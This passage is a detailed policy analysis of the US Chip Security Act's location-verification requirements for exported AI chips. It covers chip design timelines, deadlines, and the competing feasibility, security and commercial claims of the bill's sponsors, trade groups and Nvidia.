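The Congressional Budget Office's finding on private costs does not rule out an expensive chip redesign. Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, the office must say whether a bill would impose costs on companies above a yearly threshold, $214 million for 2026, and it found that this bill would not. But AI chip exporters already need a licence and have no presumption of getting one, so the office does not treat new conditions for obtaining or keeping a licence as mandates. If a chipmaker had to spend $300 million redesigning a chip to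 get its licences, none of that would count towards the threshold.

The estimate includes only one private mandate, which applies to companies that don't need a licence but help make, sell or transfer the chips. They would have to give Commerce information on request, and the office expects them to have it readily available. The finding therefore leaves out what licensed exporters would pay for firmware, landmark servers or auditors. The office also expects BIS to deny more licences, but does not estimate the lost sales.

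### Data centres with no outside connection

TechNet, a technology trade association, objects that many data centres are air-gapped, meaning their owners keep them off outside networks. Continuous location checks require a connection that these sites don't have. CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill already provides for such sites, because an inspector can visit or an American company can certify that it has kept the chips under secure control.

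The reply is right about the bill's text, and it largely answers the claim that offline sites could not comply. TechNet's objection would be strong against a rule that required pings everywhere. But the operators of a site secure enough to be offline may be unwilling to admit an inspector sent by a foreign government or to let a chip leave the building. Attestations avoid that problem only where Commerce trusts the company in charge.

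An exemption for offline sites could also attract smugglers, who could avoid pings by disconnecting their data centres. Commerce could discourage this by requiring more frequent surprise audits at offline sites, which would make isolation burdensome for owners who didn't need it.

Commerce chooses the method, so the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* overstates companies' freedom. It supports including physical checks on the grounds that companies can then decide which method suits them.

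### A reachable deadline and a weaker duty

Accepting audits and attestations would solve most of the engineering problem, because no chipmaker would need to finish a firmware update, let alone a new circuit, by the deadline. BIS could plausibly have an audit programme running in time. The main remaining problem would be a shortage of inspectors and accredited firms, which more funding can relieve much faster than it can speed up chip design.

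Whether the duty is weaker depends on what Commerce accepts. Random audits that test running chips could give better evidence about a particular building than a ping would. Scheduled visits, or attestations from companies that Commerce has hardly examined, would meet the deadline but add little to what BIS already knows. The bill still requires "reliable verification", but it applies the "significant confidence" test only to methods that aren't on its list. A lax rule might therefore survive, particularly because the bill allows so little judicial review.

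Flexibility also reduces the incentive to build anything better, because a chipmaker whose customers can comply with a yearly audit has less reason to pay for a ping system. CSET recommends starting with a flexible rule, testing the methods and then letting BIS mandate the best ones if it chooses. The June text allows this approach, although the second stage is optional.

If one company's firmware were late, Commerce could let its exports continue. Commerce has the power to vary the requirements from buyer to buyer, so it could accept audits of that company's customers until the update arrived.

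## How long does a hardware change take, and which chips could carry it?

A new circuit in a leading AI chip takes roughly 27 to 39 months from first plan to volume shipment, and about a year of that comes after engineers finish the design. If they started only once the Chip Security Act became law, the circuit could not reach customers within 180 days or one year. The deadline for enhanced mechanisms, up to four years after enactment, leaves time for one full development cycle, but chipmakers might have to wait the first two years to learn what Commerce will require.

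### The stages of development

Critics of the bill's original 180-day deadline object that major design and manufacturing changes typically take two to three years from concept through validation, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis of the bill by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The analysis does not break that figure down by stage, and chipmakers keep their detailed schedules private, so the ranges below are estimates inferred from general engineering practice and from the dates Nvidia has announced for its Rubin generation.

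| Stage | What happens | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Engineers choose the main blocks and set targets for speed, power and size | 6–9 months |
| Circuit design and checking | They turn the plan into circuits, simulate them and draw the layout | 9–18 months |
| Tape-out | They run the last checks and send the layout to the factory | Days or weeks, within the design time |
| Mask making | A mask shop writes the stencils for each layer | 2–6 weeks |
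| Fabrication | The factory builds up the first wafers, layer by layer | 2–4 months |
| Packaging and testing | The first chips get their memory and outside connections | 2–8 weeks |
| Bring-up | Engineers switch on the samples, run software and look for faults | 1–3 months |
| Qualification | The chipmaker and its customers stress the chips and test whole servers | 2–4 months, partly during bring-up |
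| Volume production | Many more wafers go through the factory, packaging and server assembly | 4–6 months, partly during qualification |

The stages up to tape-out take 15 to 27 months in total. The later stages take about a year if all goes well. They overlap because a chipmaker usually orders production wafers before it has finished testing the samples.

Fabrication is slow because a leading chip has around 80 patterned layers, and the factory must finish each one before it starts the next. At a typical pace of one to one and a half days per layer, a wafer takes about three to four months. The factory can speed up a few urgent wafers by moving them to the front of every queue. Qualification also has a minimum length, because in one standard test engineers run a batch of chips hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

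### What Rubin's dates show

Rubin is the best available check on these estimates because Nvidia announced several of its milestones. Jensen Huang said on August 22, 2025 that the company had taped out six new chips for it (Taipei Times, 2025). The chips were in the factory five days later (NVIDIA, *Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). On November 19, Nvidia said that finished silicon had come back and bring-up was going well (NVIDIA, *Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). Production shipments began in August 2026 (NVIDIA, *Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026).

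Rubin therefore took about three months from tape-out to working samples, and about nine more to reach production shipments. The three months are approximate because Huang said only that tape-out had already happened, not when, and because some samples may have arrived before the November call.

The nine months included time for corrections. TrendForce's *Jensen Huang Visits Taiwan as Rubin Trial Production Nears* (2025) cites a Taiwanese newspaper report that trial production would start in October 2025 and that Nvidia would complete the final design by March 2026. If that was the plan, Nvidia had about five months to find and correct faults. TrendForce's account is second-hand, however, and Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong* (2026) reports that Huang was already describing the chips as in production in January 2026, though "production" can mean anything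 from the first few wafers to full volume.

There is less public information about the work before tape-out. Nvidia first showed Rubin on its roadmap in June 2024, according to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia*. That was 14 months before Huang confirmed the tape-out and 26 months before production shipments. Engineers must have started earlier, so 26 months is a minimum for the whole project, which fits the CSIS figure reasonably well.

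Nvidia releases a new generation of chips nearly every year by developing several generations at once, so its release schedule can make chip design look faster than it is. When the first Rubin servers were reaching customers, its engineers were already well into designing the chips for 2028.

### When engineers can still add a security block

Adding a security block is easiest during the architecture stage, when engineers can accommodate it by changing a plan. The block needs space, power, a protected route to the chip's outside connections and a role in the start-up sequence.

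During circuit design, engineers can still add a small block, especially one that has already worked in another chip, but they have to fit it around its neighbours and check how it interacts with them. In the last few months before tape-out, even a tiny block may push other circuits out of place. Engineers then have to recheck whether signals arrive on time and whether every part gets enough power. A mistake in a security block can be particularly serious because it could expose the key the block protects or stop the chip from starting.

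Adding a new block after tape-out requires a respin. Some of a chip's code is also fixed by then, because the first instructions it runs at start-up are usually in read-only memory built into the circuits. Firmware updates can change only what happens after those instructions.

A late change to one chip can delay a whole rack. Nvidia's Rubin platform combines a main processor, an AI chip, network cards and several kinds of switch, and the company can't ship a complete rack until all of them work. Nvidia also books factory and packaging capacity long in advance, and a chipmaker that misses its slot may struggle to get another. In August 2026, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, expected supply to limit sales at least until the company's 2028 fiscal year ends in January 2028.

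A leading AI chip costs $500 million or more to design, according to CSIS, and projections for the newest manufacturing processes exceed $700 million. Nvidia's Rubin brought in $20 billion in the quarter to October 2026 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). A three-month delay could therefore have postponed sales worth many times the design cost, although some customers would have bought the previous generation instead. A chipmaker will be very reluctant to risk such a delay for a feature that customers haven't asked for.

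### The cost of a respin, and Blackwell in 2024

The time a respin takes depends mostly on which layers have to change. A chip's transistors are in its lower layers, and the wiring that connects them is above. Designers often scatter spare transistors across a chip so they can fix some faults by changing only the wiring. The factory can hold back a few wafers once their transistors are finished and add the new wiring to them later, which saves a month or two.

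Based on the stage estimates above, a wiring-only respin takes roughly two to five months. A full respin takes about five to ten months, including a month or so to correct the design and another to test the new samples. A new security block would normally require a full respin because it needs its own transistors, and designing the block would take additional time.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips are an example of a fairly mild correction. The company sent samples to customers in the quarter that ended in July 2024. It also found that too few of the chips on each wafer worked, so it changed the masks to raise the yield, the share that work. In late August, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the change was complete and that "there were no functional changes necessary", according to Fierce Sensors.

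It is not entirely clear how much time the correction added. Reports in early August 2024 put the delay at three months or more, according to CRN's *Nvidia*, and one said the first Blackwell design had moved from the third quarter to the fourth. Nvidia did not confirm a delay. It said production would ramp up in its fourth fiscal quarter, which began in late October. Fortune (2024) judged this consistent with the earlier plan to ship in the second half of the year, though late in that period.

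Three months would fit a respin that changed only the wiring, but Nvidia did not say which layers it changed. Either way, the correction did not change what Blackwell's circuits did. With a new location feature, engineers would also have to show that the added circuits worked, were secure and had not broken anything else.

### Which chips will be on sale at each deadline

Nvidia's current roadmap schedules Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028, Tom's Hardware reported after the company's March 2026 conference. 凤凰网's *英伟达加速推进下代芯片架构* (2026), a supply-chain report on a Chinese news site, puts Feynman in the second half of 2028 and reports that Nvidia is already shifting engineers and suppliers towards it. In 2025, AMD said it planned to ship its MI400 series in 2026 and its MI500 series in 2027.

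The table assumes that the bill becomes law on December 31, 2026 and that other chips need about as long after tape-out as Rubin did. Entries in italics are inferences.

| Generation | First shipments | Tape-out | Circuits at enactment | First deadline by which it is on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell | Already shipping | Done | Fixed | 180 days |
| Nvidia Rubin | August 2026 | By August 2025 | Fixed | 180 days |
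| AMD MI400 | Planned for 2026 | *2025 or early 2026* | *Fixed* | *180 days* |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | Planned for 2027 | *2026* | *Probably fixed* | *One year* |
| AMD MI500 | Planned for 2027 | *2026* | *Probably fixed* | *One year* |
| Nvidia Feynman | Expected in late 2028 | *Late 2027* | *Design well under way* | *Four years* |
| Nvidia's 2029 generation | *Late 2029* | *Late 2028* | *Architecture at most* | *Four years* |
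| Nvidia's 2030 generation | *Late 2030* | *Late 2029* | *Not begun* | *Four years, barely* |

After 180 days, on June 29, 2027, exporters would be selling chips whose circuits were already final when the bill became law. Many would be Nvidia Rubins. According to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion*, the investment bank Nomura recently cut its estimate of Rubin-family deliveries in 2026 to 1.63 million units and moved more deliveries into 2027.

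The only likely additions by the one-year date are Rubin Ultra and the MI500. A chip that first ships in December 2027 would probably tape out in about December 2026, just as the bill became law. So the designers of both products would be finishing their work, or would have finished it, before Commerce published anything.

Nvidia reportedly dropped a version of Rubin Ultra with four large pieces of silicon in one package and chose a two-piece design because it was worried about manufacturing (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*). A week later, a report citing the analyst firm SemiAnalysis said the rack meant to hold Rubin Ultra had been delayed to 2028 because of trouble with a large circuit board (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact but did not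 address the rack (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). In November, Nvidia again described the roadmap as on track.

If these reports are right, a chipmaker can change a product quite late. But going from four pieces to two makes a package simpler, and a redesigned rack can hold chips with the same circuits as before. Neither change would have given Nvidia an easy chance to add a security block to the silicon.

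Feynman's circuits are probably still in design at the end of 2026, so Nvidia could perhaps add a small, proven block if it decided to very soon. Under the June 2026 text, however, Commerce's first report is not due until July 29, 2027, when Feynman would be close to tape-out. A late change would also be risky because, according to the Chinese report, Feynman is expected to use a new manufacturing process and stacked pieces of silicon. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, is reportedly planning to produce 50,000 wafers a month with that stacking method by the end of 2027, partly to prepare for Feynman.

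At the four-year date, a new circuit could be in some of the chips on sale but not all, because older generations stay on the market for years. Nvidia's Hopper generation brought in about $2 billion in its 13th quarter, in late 2025, and the company was still shipping Hopper chips to customers in China under licence in the summer of 2026. If later generations last as long, exporters will still be selling Rubin Ultra and Feynman at the end of 2030. A rule requiring a new circuit in every exported chip would force them to withdraw these products early, unless Commerce exempted designs taped out before a certain date.

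### What new circuits could do that firmware cannot

New circuits could let a chip reply to pings faster and with more regular timing. The time it spends signing replies would then add much less to the maximum distance at which it could be located.

A small circuit that only answered pings could take almost exactly the same time to answer each one. If it always replied in 0.04 to 0.05 ms, the server could safely subtract 0.04 ms, and the remaining 0.01 ms of uncertainty would add only 1 km to the estimated distance. These figures are illustrative, since nobody seems to have published measurements for such a circuit in an AI chip.

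This improvement would matter mainly near a restricted border, as in Hanoi. Firmware that sets up a temporary key before the timing starts may provide most of the same benefit. A circuit inside the AI chip also can't reduce the delay as the reply passes through the server's processor, the network card and the internet.

Better protection for the secret key is a stronger reason to change the hardware. Scher and Thiergart call the key the main security issue for on-chip location checks. A smuggler who extracted it could put it in an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would answer every ping while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Neither faster replies nor more landmarks would expose the deception.

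Engineers have several ways to make a key harder to steal. Each time it powers on, a chip can derive its key from tiny manufacturing differences, so there is no stored key to find when the power is off. A fine mesh of wires over the sensitive circuits can detect drilling. Other sensors can detect the abnormal voltages or temperatures that attackers use to cause errors that leak secrets, and the chip can then erase those secrets. Bank card makers have used such defences for decades, but these are harder to build into a large AI chip, which runs hot and draws a lot of power.

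A new circuit would matter even more for a chip made without a usable key. A smaller company might have such chips, in which case even basic location verification could depend on its next design.

CSIS warns that new circuits could also increase power use, heat and delay, and that any feature that contacts an outside server could give attackers a new way in. Huizenga's June 2026 text would have Commerce study how each enhancement affects performance, what new vulnerabilities it might introduce, and how much it would cost to defeat on a large scale.

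The cost of defeating a protection is probably the most useful of these for deciding whether new silicon is worthwhile. If stealing a key from an existing chip already costs more than a smuggler can earn from that chip, making the key harder to steal would do little more to deter smugglers. It would still matter against a state, which may care more about having the chips than about the cost.

### A separate security processor

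Chipmakers might be able to put the new circuits outside the AI chip. Scher and Thiergart describe a proposal called FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, in which a separate secure processor sits beside the AI chip and controls or records some of what it does. An enclosure around both can destroy the AI chip if it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

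That is quicker than the 27 to 39 months for a new AI chip, mainly because a security processor can be much simpler and doesn't need the latest manufacturing process. If the processor had a fault, the chipmaker would not have to respin the AI chip. But the estimate covers only design and testing. Companies would still have to make the devices in large numbers, and somebody would have to install them without damaging expensive servers or interfering with their cooling.

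The June text limits hardware mandates, so Commerce might find it easier to justify an added processor as an anti-tampering measure than as a location mechanism. Chipmakers could also offer the processor voluntarily. Commerce's reports to Congress must include any recommendations for more flexible export rules for products with enhanced mechanisms, so a buyer might accept the processor in exchange for an easier licence.

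### Four years, or two

The last date for enhanced mechanisms based on the first assessment fits a design cycle much better than the one-year deadline does. A chipmaker that started a new architecture on the day of enactment could ship it 27 to 39 months later, between the end of March 2029 and the end of March 2030. That would leave at least nine months before the last date, enough time for a respin.

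But a company that started then would have to guess what to build, because the first assessment of enhanced mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2028. The table shows how much depends on when the chipmaker learns this.

| When the chipmaker starts | Ready to ship | Compared with December 31, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| At enactment, December 31, 2026 | March 2029–March 2030 | 9–21 months early |
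| After the first report, July 29, 2027 | October 2029–October 2030 | 2–14 months early |
| After the assessment, December 31, 2028, with a new architecture | March 2031–March 2032 | 3–15 months late |
| After the assessment, in a chip whose architecture has space for the block | September 2030–June 2031 | 3 months early to 6 months late |

A chipmaker that waited for the assessment before starting from scratch would be late even if every stage went quickly. It would do better to reserve some space and power in advance for a security block in a chip already under development. This costs little compared with a respin, but a company that competes on speed may not want to leave part of its chip empty.

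Commerce's first report, due 17 months before the assessment, must identify research that would make chip security mechanisms more robust. If it described the likely functions in enough detail for engineers to start work, rather than just listing promising topics, they would have time for a full cycle.

It is also unclear from the text whether Commerce could issue a requirement within the two years but delay its effective date. If it could, a rule issued in late 2030 might, for example, apply only to chips that tape out after 2031. Such a delay would be the simplest way to fit the law to the design cycle, but chipmakers can't assume they will get one.

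### A target that changes every year

After the first assessment, Commerce would have to make a new one every year for three years. A project that began in January 2029 would ship in spring 2031 at the earliest, and Commerce could make two or three new assessments before then. The first new one would be due at the end of 2029, probably in the middle of circuit design, and the second could come after tape-out.

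This arrangement is bad for designers if each assessment can lead to a different requirement. The duty applies when a chip is exported, not when it is designed, so a chip that met the 2028 recommendations could fall short of a requirement based on the 2030 ones. Its maker could then fix the circuits only with a respin. Companies might reasonably wait for the requirements to settle, which would delay the protection the assessments are meant to encourage.

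Still, annual reviews make sense for the parts of the system that are easy to change. Attackers will find new weaknesses. Chipmakers can respond by updating firmware, and landmark operators can respond by tightening limits. Commerce could keep the hardware requirement steady by stating what a circuit must achieve, such as resisting a certain kind of attack, and by fixing that standard for any chip that tapes out within a set period. CSIS recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards body, review whether on-chip controls are feasible before Commerce requires any. A published standard from that review would give designers a more stable target than a yearly report.

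### What AI tools could shorten

If AI made chip design much faster, these schedules would be too long. There is some evidence that AI already helps. In August 2026, Kress said that Nvidia's growing use of AI tools had raised its engineers' productivity and would continue to do so. She gave no figure for the time saved, and she mentioned the tools as a reason for the company's rising operating expenses. More productive engineers may also design more products, or more complicated ones, in the same time.

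The Chinese supply-chain report suggests that Nvidia has brought Feynman's mass production forward, but it doesn't say by how much or connect the change with AI. Rubin's designers had finished by August 2025, so its schedule is little guide to what engineers could do with the much stronger tools of late 2026, let alone those of 2029.

Circuit design and checking have the most to gain from AI. Engineers describe circuits in code, write tests for them and search for the causes of failures, which resembles the software work that AI already does well. AI could also help them try more architectures and find faults more quickly during bring-up. A security block is particularly well suited to AI-assisted design because it is small and its designers can state precisely what it must never do, such as release the key.

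If AI halved the time before tape-out from 15 to 27 months to 7.5 to 13.5 months, a new chip would take about 20 to 26 months, including a year for the later stages. A company that waited for the 2028 assessment could then ship a new circuit between August 2030 and February 2031, and would have a good chance of meeting the final date. This case is hypothetical but plausible, so chip design may not always take two to three years.

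The same improvement would not make the one-year deadline achievable. Even if AI had produced a perfect design on the day of enactment, the chip would still have needed about a year to go from tape-out to production shipments at Rubin's pace. Faster computing can speed up some of the preparation. Samsung, for example, uses Nvidia software that does the calculations behind mask patterns up to 20 times faster, but those calculations are only part of a stage that lasts a few weeks.

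After that, most of the time goes on physical work. The factory has to deposit, pattern and etch one layer after another, packaging plants have to attach the memory, and one stress test runs chips for 1,000 hours. Better software may reduce mistakes and therefore respins, which could save several months on a project that would otherwise have needed one. It can't do much about a shortage of factory capacity, because new capacity takes years to build.

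## What did chipmakers and sponsors say about feasibility, and does the record bear them out?

The public argument over the Chip Security Act has been mostly about pings and software, not new circuits. Since May 2025 the bill's sponsors have said that the technology exists, and trade groups have answered that nobody has tested it. Both can be right, because people use "feasible" for three claims: that a chipmaker can build a location check, that it can deploy one securely across its products by the deadline, and that the check's benefits justify any loss of trust and sales. The record largely supports the sponsors' claim that chipmakers can build a check. There is much less evidence about whether they can deploy one securely by a given date, and both sides have offered mainly predictions about trust and sales.

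### The sponsors' opening claim

When lawmakers introduced the bill, they said the technology to carry it out already existed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Bill Foster, who had designed several chips during his scientific career and was preparing his own bill, made a similar claim that month, adding that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips. The independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed with him.

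Two sources said that Alphabet, Google's parent company, already tracked its own AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. But Alphabet owns both the chips and the buildings, so its system doesn't have to work when the chips' owner is trying to fake their location.

Nvidia first responded by denying there was a problem. Jensen Huang told reporters in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China, a remark that The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* contrasted with the new bill.

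By July, supporters could point to the H100 prototype. The Foundation for American Innovation reported on July 18 that, according to its makers, "a small team of generalist software engineers" had built it over a few weeks. That is good evidence that the basic idea takes little work to build, but it has little bearing on whether thousands of customers would open their firewalls or how smugglers would respond.

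### Seven associations ask for a review

On July 21, 2025, seven technology trade associations wrote to the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee to oppose the bill. They included TechNet, the Consumer Technology Association and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and AMD. The associations objected that nobody had validated the requirements at "a global deployment scale" or tested them for security, for reliability or against people trying to defeat them. They wrote that demonstrations in closed, controlled settings could not substitute for large-scale use, but they did not argue that location checks were impossible.

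They asked Congress first to fund export enforcement properly and find out how big the smuggling problem was and whether other tools would deal with it better. They also wanted real-world tests, and an open review of feasibility and standards led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), before Congress enacted any technical requirement. The letter set no deadline for the review and did not specify what result would be good enough.

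NIST can take years to set a full standard. The Advanced Encryption Standard took from January 1997 to November 2001, and encryption that can resist quantum computers took from December 2016 to August 2024. Those were contests to choose new algorithms. A feasibility review should be far quicker, because a ping can use existing ones. Even so, a one-year review starting on the date of the letter would have delayed enactment until July 2026, and the original 180-day requirement would then have fallen due in January 2027.

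The associations discussed only geolocation in their letter, although the draft substitute dated July 15, six days earlier, already accepted audits and company certifications. They raised concerns about chips already in use, which the bill mostly leaves alone, and offline data centres, which an inspector can visit. Their point about hostile testing was much stronger, and it still applies if Commerce chooses to verify location with pings.

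### What Nvidia told Washington and Beijing

By then Nvidia was also facing questions from China. The United States had just allowed it to sell Chinese customers the H20, a chip with reduced performance, when Chinese regulators summoned its executives over possible "tracking and positioning" functions. Nvidia responded with a blog post in English and Chinese denying that its chips contained backdoors, kill switches or spyware, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The company also urged American policymakers to drop ideas for tracking or disabling chips through hardware, which it called a "gift to hackers and hostile actors".

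Nvidia firmly rejected hardware controls but treated software differently. CAIS Action Fund quotes the company as writing that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors" and as saying that software-based location verification was "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia could hardly claim after that that a location check was impossible to make. Still, developing a feature is easier than deploying it securely, and a smuggler can switch off a feature that the user controls.

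Nvidia had good reason to say little more. Anything it told Congress about how well it could locate chips would also reach Beijing, where regulators already suspected it of tracking them. This may explain part of the gap between its public statements and what it reportedly said in private. When Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built location software, it offered the software as an optional service, consistent with its earlier position on user control.

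### "Potentially infeasible" and "of course we can do this"

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", Newsroom America reported. This was hard to defend as a description of the whole bill, because drafts had accepted audits for eight months and Nvidia, a member of the association, had already demonstrated location software. The objection was more reasonable for a secure ping on every member's chips within a year, since other companies may have had much more work left than Nvidia.

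The sponsors were making a more modest case by then. In their letter to the Commerce Secretary that month, Tom Cotton and Bill Huizenga conceded that no tool was foolproof and argued that new checks would help American companies sell abroad with more confidence.

Six companies made the commercial argument in a June letter to congressional leaders. They called the added requirements "technically feasible" and predicted that verification would bring faster export approvals and bigger deals, according to NBC News Clone's *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, an adapted copy of an NBC News story. The signatories included Multibeam, Fortaegis and GeoComply, which checks online customers' locations for companies such as FanDuel and the BBC. They have relevant expertise, but they would probably also gain business from the law.

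In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on November 12, 2026, Foster said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could carry out the bill's measures. He recalled that when technical safeguards came up, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". He also said "they never put anything in writing", and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his description.

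Foster's account is second-hand, and he has an interest in the bill as a co-sponsor. It is still believable because it matches what Nvidia had already built. But the bill accepts inspections and attestations as well as pings, and Foster's account does not make clear how secure a system the representatives had in mind or how soon they could deliver it. Newsroom America reports that he did not ask them why Nvidia wasn't already using such tools voluntarily.

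Eighteen days later, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which it described as a secure tool for verifying the identity and location of products for BIS audits. Nvidia thus came close to confirming publicly what Foster said he had heard in private, at least for a basic check on its newer chips.

### Huang's testimony in December

Huang appeared before Congress twice in the first days of December. According to Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026), he had resigned on November 12 over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for possible chip diversion, and the board had reinstated him on November 23. Much of the questioning was about that relationship and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed.

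House members questioned Nvidia CEO Huang in private for more than 11 hours on December 1, Mollman reported. The committees counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). Those totals cover the whole interview, so we can't tell from them what he knows about location technology.

In written testimony to the Senate two days later, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that Nvidia had "developed and deployed" Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". A year earlier, the company had declined to say whether the software could prevent smuggling. Huang added that no company could stop smuggling alone and that industry and government had to work together. In the statement, he neither mentioned the Chip Security Act nor said whether Nvidia could meet a one-year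 deadline.

In an exchange with Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, Huang said Nvidia had checked on Megaspeed by visiting sites and comparing the inventory in the data centres with what it had shipped (Decoding Fox News, 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee*). He testified that Nvidia had found no evidence in these checks to substantiate the claims of diversion. But he said the company was learning about Megaspeed's affiliates from press reports, "just as you are", and did not yet know all of them.

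Site visits can't reach an undisclosed affiliate. A ping can check a chip's location without anyone knowing the affiliate's address, but only if the chip is connected and enrolled. The Megaspeed case is some evidence that location technology could add to what Nvidia already does, but it can't show that the technology would have caught a buyer who chose not to install it.

### Which claim each piece of evidence supports

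The table sorts the main evidence by the three claims.

| Evidence | A chipmaker can build it | It can deploy it securely by the date | It is worth the cost in trust and sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 prototype | Strong | None | None |
| Alphabet's reported tracking of its own chips | Moderate, from unnamed sources | Some, but without dishonest owners | None |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Strong for its newer chips | Some, from owners who volunteered | A little, since customers accepted it |
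| Foster's account | Moderate, second-hand | None | None |
| Chinese regulators' questions | None | None | Some, for sales to China |

Fleet Intelligence is the only item with published numbers at any scale. It has more than 100,000 enrolled chips, enough to show that the software works in ordinary data centres. The figures that matter most for a mandate are still missing: how often an honest customer fails the location check, how accurate the check is near China's border, and how long it resists a skilled attacker.

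Nvidia could probably produce the first of these from its own records, but outsiders can't, so the public debate relies heavily on short quotations from people who want the bill to pass or fail.

### Trust and security

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy makes the most complete security case against the bill. It also publicises the work of the Cybersecurity Coalition, one of the seven associations behind the July 2025 letter. Chipmakers sell the same chips to American agencies, allied governments and operators of critical infrastructure. The centre warns that attackers who found a flaw in the location feature might learn where sensitive machines were, or use the feature to break in and disable them. Older chips could carry the flaw for years after the rules had changed.

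The security risk depends on where the feature sits. A server program that only requests a signed reply from the chip adds fairly little risk, because recent Nvidia chips can already identify themselves to a remote party. New firmware in the chip's security controller is riskier, since a mistake there could expose the secret key. CAIS Action Fund responds that a software update would introduce "no new hardware vulnerabilities". That may well be true, but it doesn't cover the rest of the system. For example, a registry of the owner and site of every exported AI chip would be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services, even if the chips themselves were secure.

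Both sides have overstated what the bill does about kill switches. The original version told Commerce to study ways of modifying chips that smugglers had acquired. The centre concluded from this that manufacturers would "in effect" be installing a kill switch, but the instruction was only to study such changes, and the July 2025 draft dropped it. CAIS Action Fund claims that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, but the provision it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the bill as requiring them.

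CAIS Action Fund also overstates the bill's privacy protections. It argues that location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But every version of the bill would let Commerce keep a record of exported chips' locations and users, and the June 2026 text broadened its power to collect that information. Customers who object to giving a foreign government a list of their equipment are right about what the bill allows, whether or not their objection should decide the matter.

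The centre compares location checks with the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. CAIS Action Fund replies that a ping reads none of the chip's data, and the comparison does fail on that point. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw that let users keep Clipper's encryption while blocking the government's access. The centre misdescribes this flaw as a route to unauthorised access. It is more relevant to smuggling, because a smuggler with a copied key would defeat a location check in a similar way.

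### Lost sales

The centre predicts that added components, power use and processing would make American chips less attractive, and that buyers would turn to other suppliers, including Chinese ones. The concern about components, power and processing applies to new circuits, but exchanging a few dozen short messages would make no noticeable difference to a chip that performs trillions of operations a second. The concern about buyers' trust is more plausible. The H20 episode partly supports it, because Chinese regulators objected to the mere possibility of tracking, but Chinese buyers are unusual because the controls are aimed at them.

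Supporters predict the opposite. CAIS Action Fund argues that without verification the government must either block sales to risky regions or tolerate smuggling, so better evidence should open markets. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because the bill does not promise exporters a licence for installing location software. The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to deny more licences under the bill. Some extra sales might follow if Commerce chose to reward compliance, but neither side has estimated how many.

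In the short run, Nvidia would probably lose few sales to location checks. It expects supply to limit its sales at least until January 2028, around the time a one-year deadline would fall. If a buyer turned down chips because of location checks before then, Nvidia could probably sell them to someone else. The risk of losing sales is greater later, once supply catches up with demand and buyers have had time to try other chips.

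### Who gains from each answer

If the shortage lets Nvidia sell everything it makes, it doesn't need smugglers as customers. That complicates the usual account of its motives, in which, as CAIS Action Fund argues, companies profit from every chip they sell, wherever it ends up. The argument does hold for any single sale. Van Hollen raised a related point when he asked why Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed while American companies were asking for the same chips. Huang replied that America was a large part of the world's computing market, not all of it.

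Nvidia has other reasons to resist a mandate. Exporters must not ignore warning signs, and a tracking system would produce many more of them. Nvidia would have to investigate or report them, or explain why it had not. It would also have to pay for support and reassure foreign customers. The trade associations represent companies with the same concerns, as well as smaller ones that could fall behind Nvidia if Commerce required a feature that only Nvidia had ready.

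On the other side, the tracking companies would gain customers. Foster will find it easier to argue for his planned bill on licences to operate chips if people accept that chips can already report their location. CAIS Action Fund campaigns on AI safety and wants tighter control over powerful chips.

Statements that cut against the speaker's interest therefore deserve extra weight. Nvidia weakened its industry's case by deploying location software, as did the Foundation for American Innovation its own by acknowledging that software checks are easier to fool than hardware. Together, these admissions show that a basic check works but that a determined owner may be able to beat it, which describes the technology better than either side's slogans do.

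### Proof before a mandate

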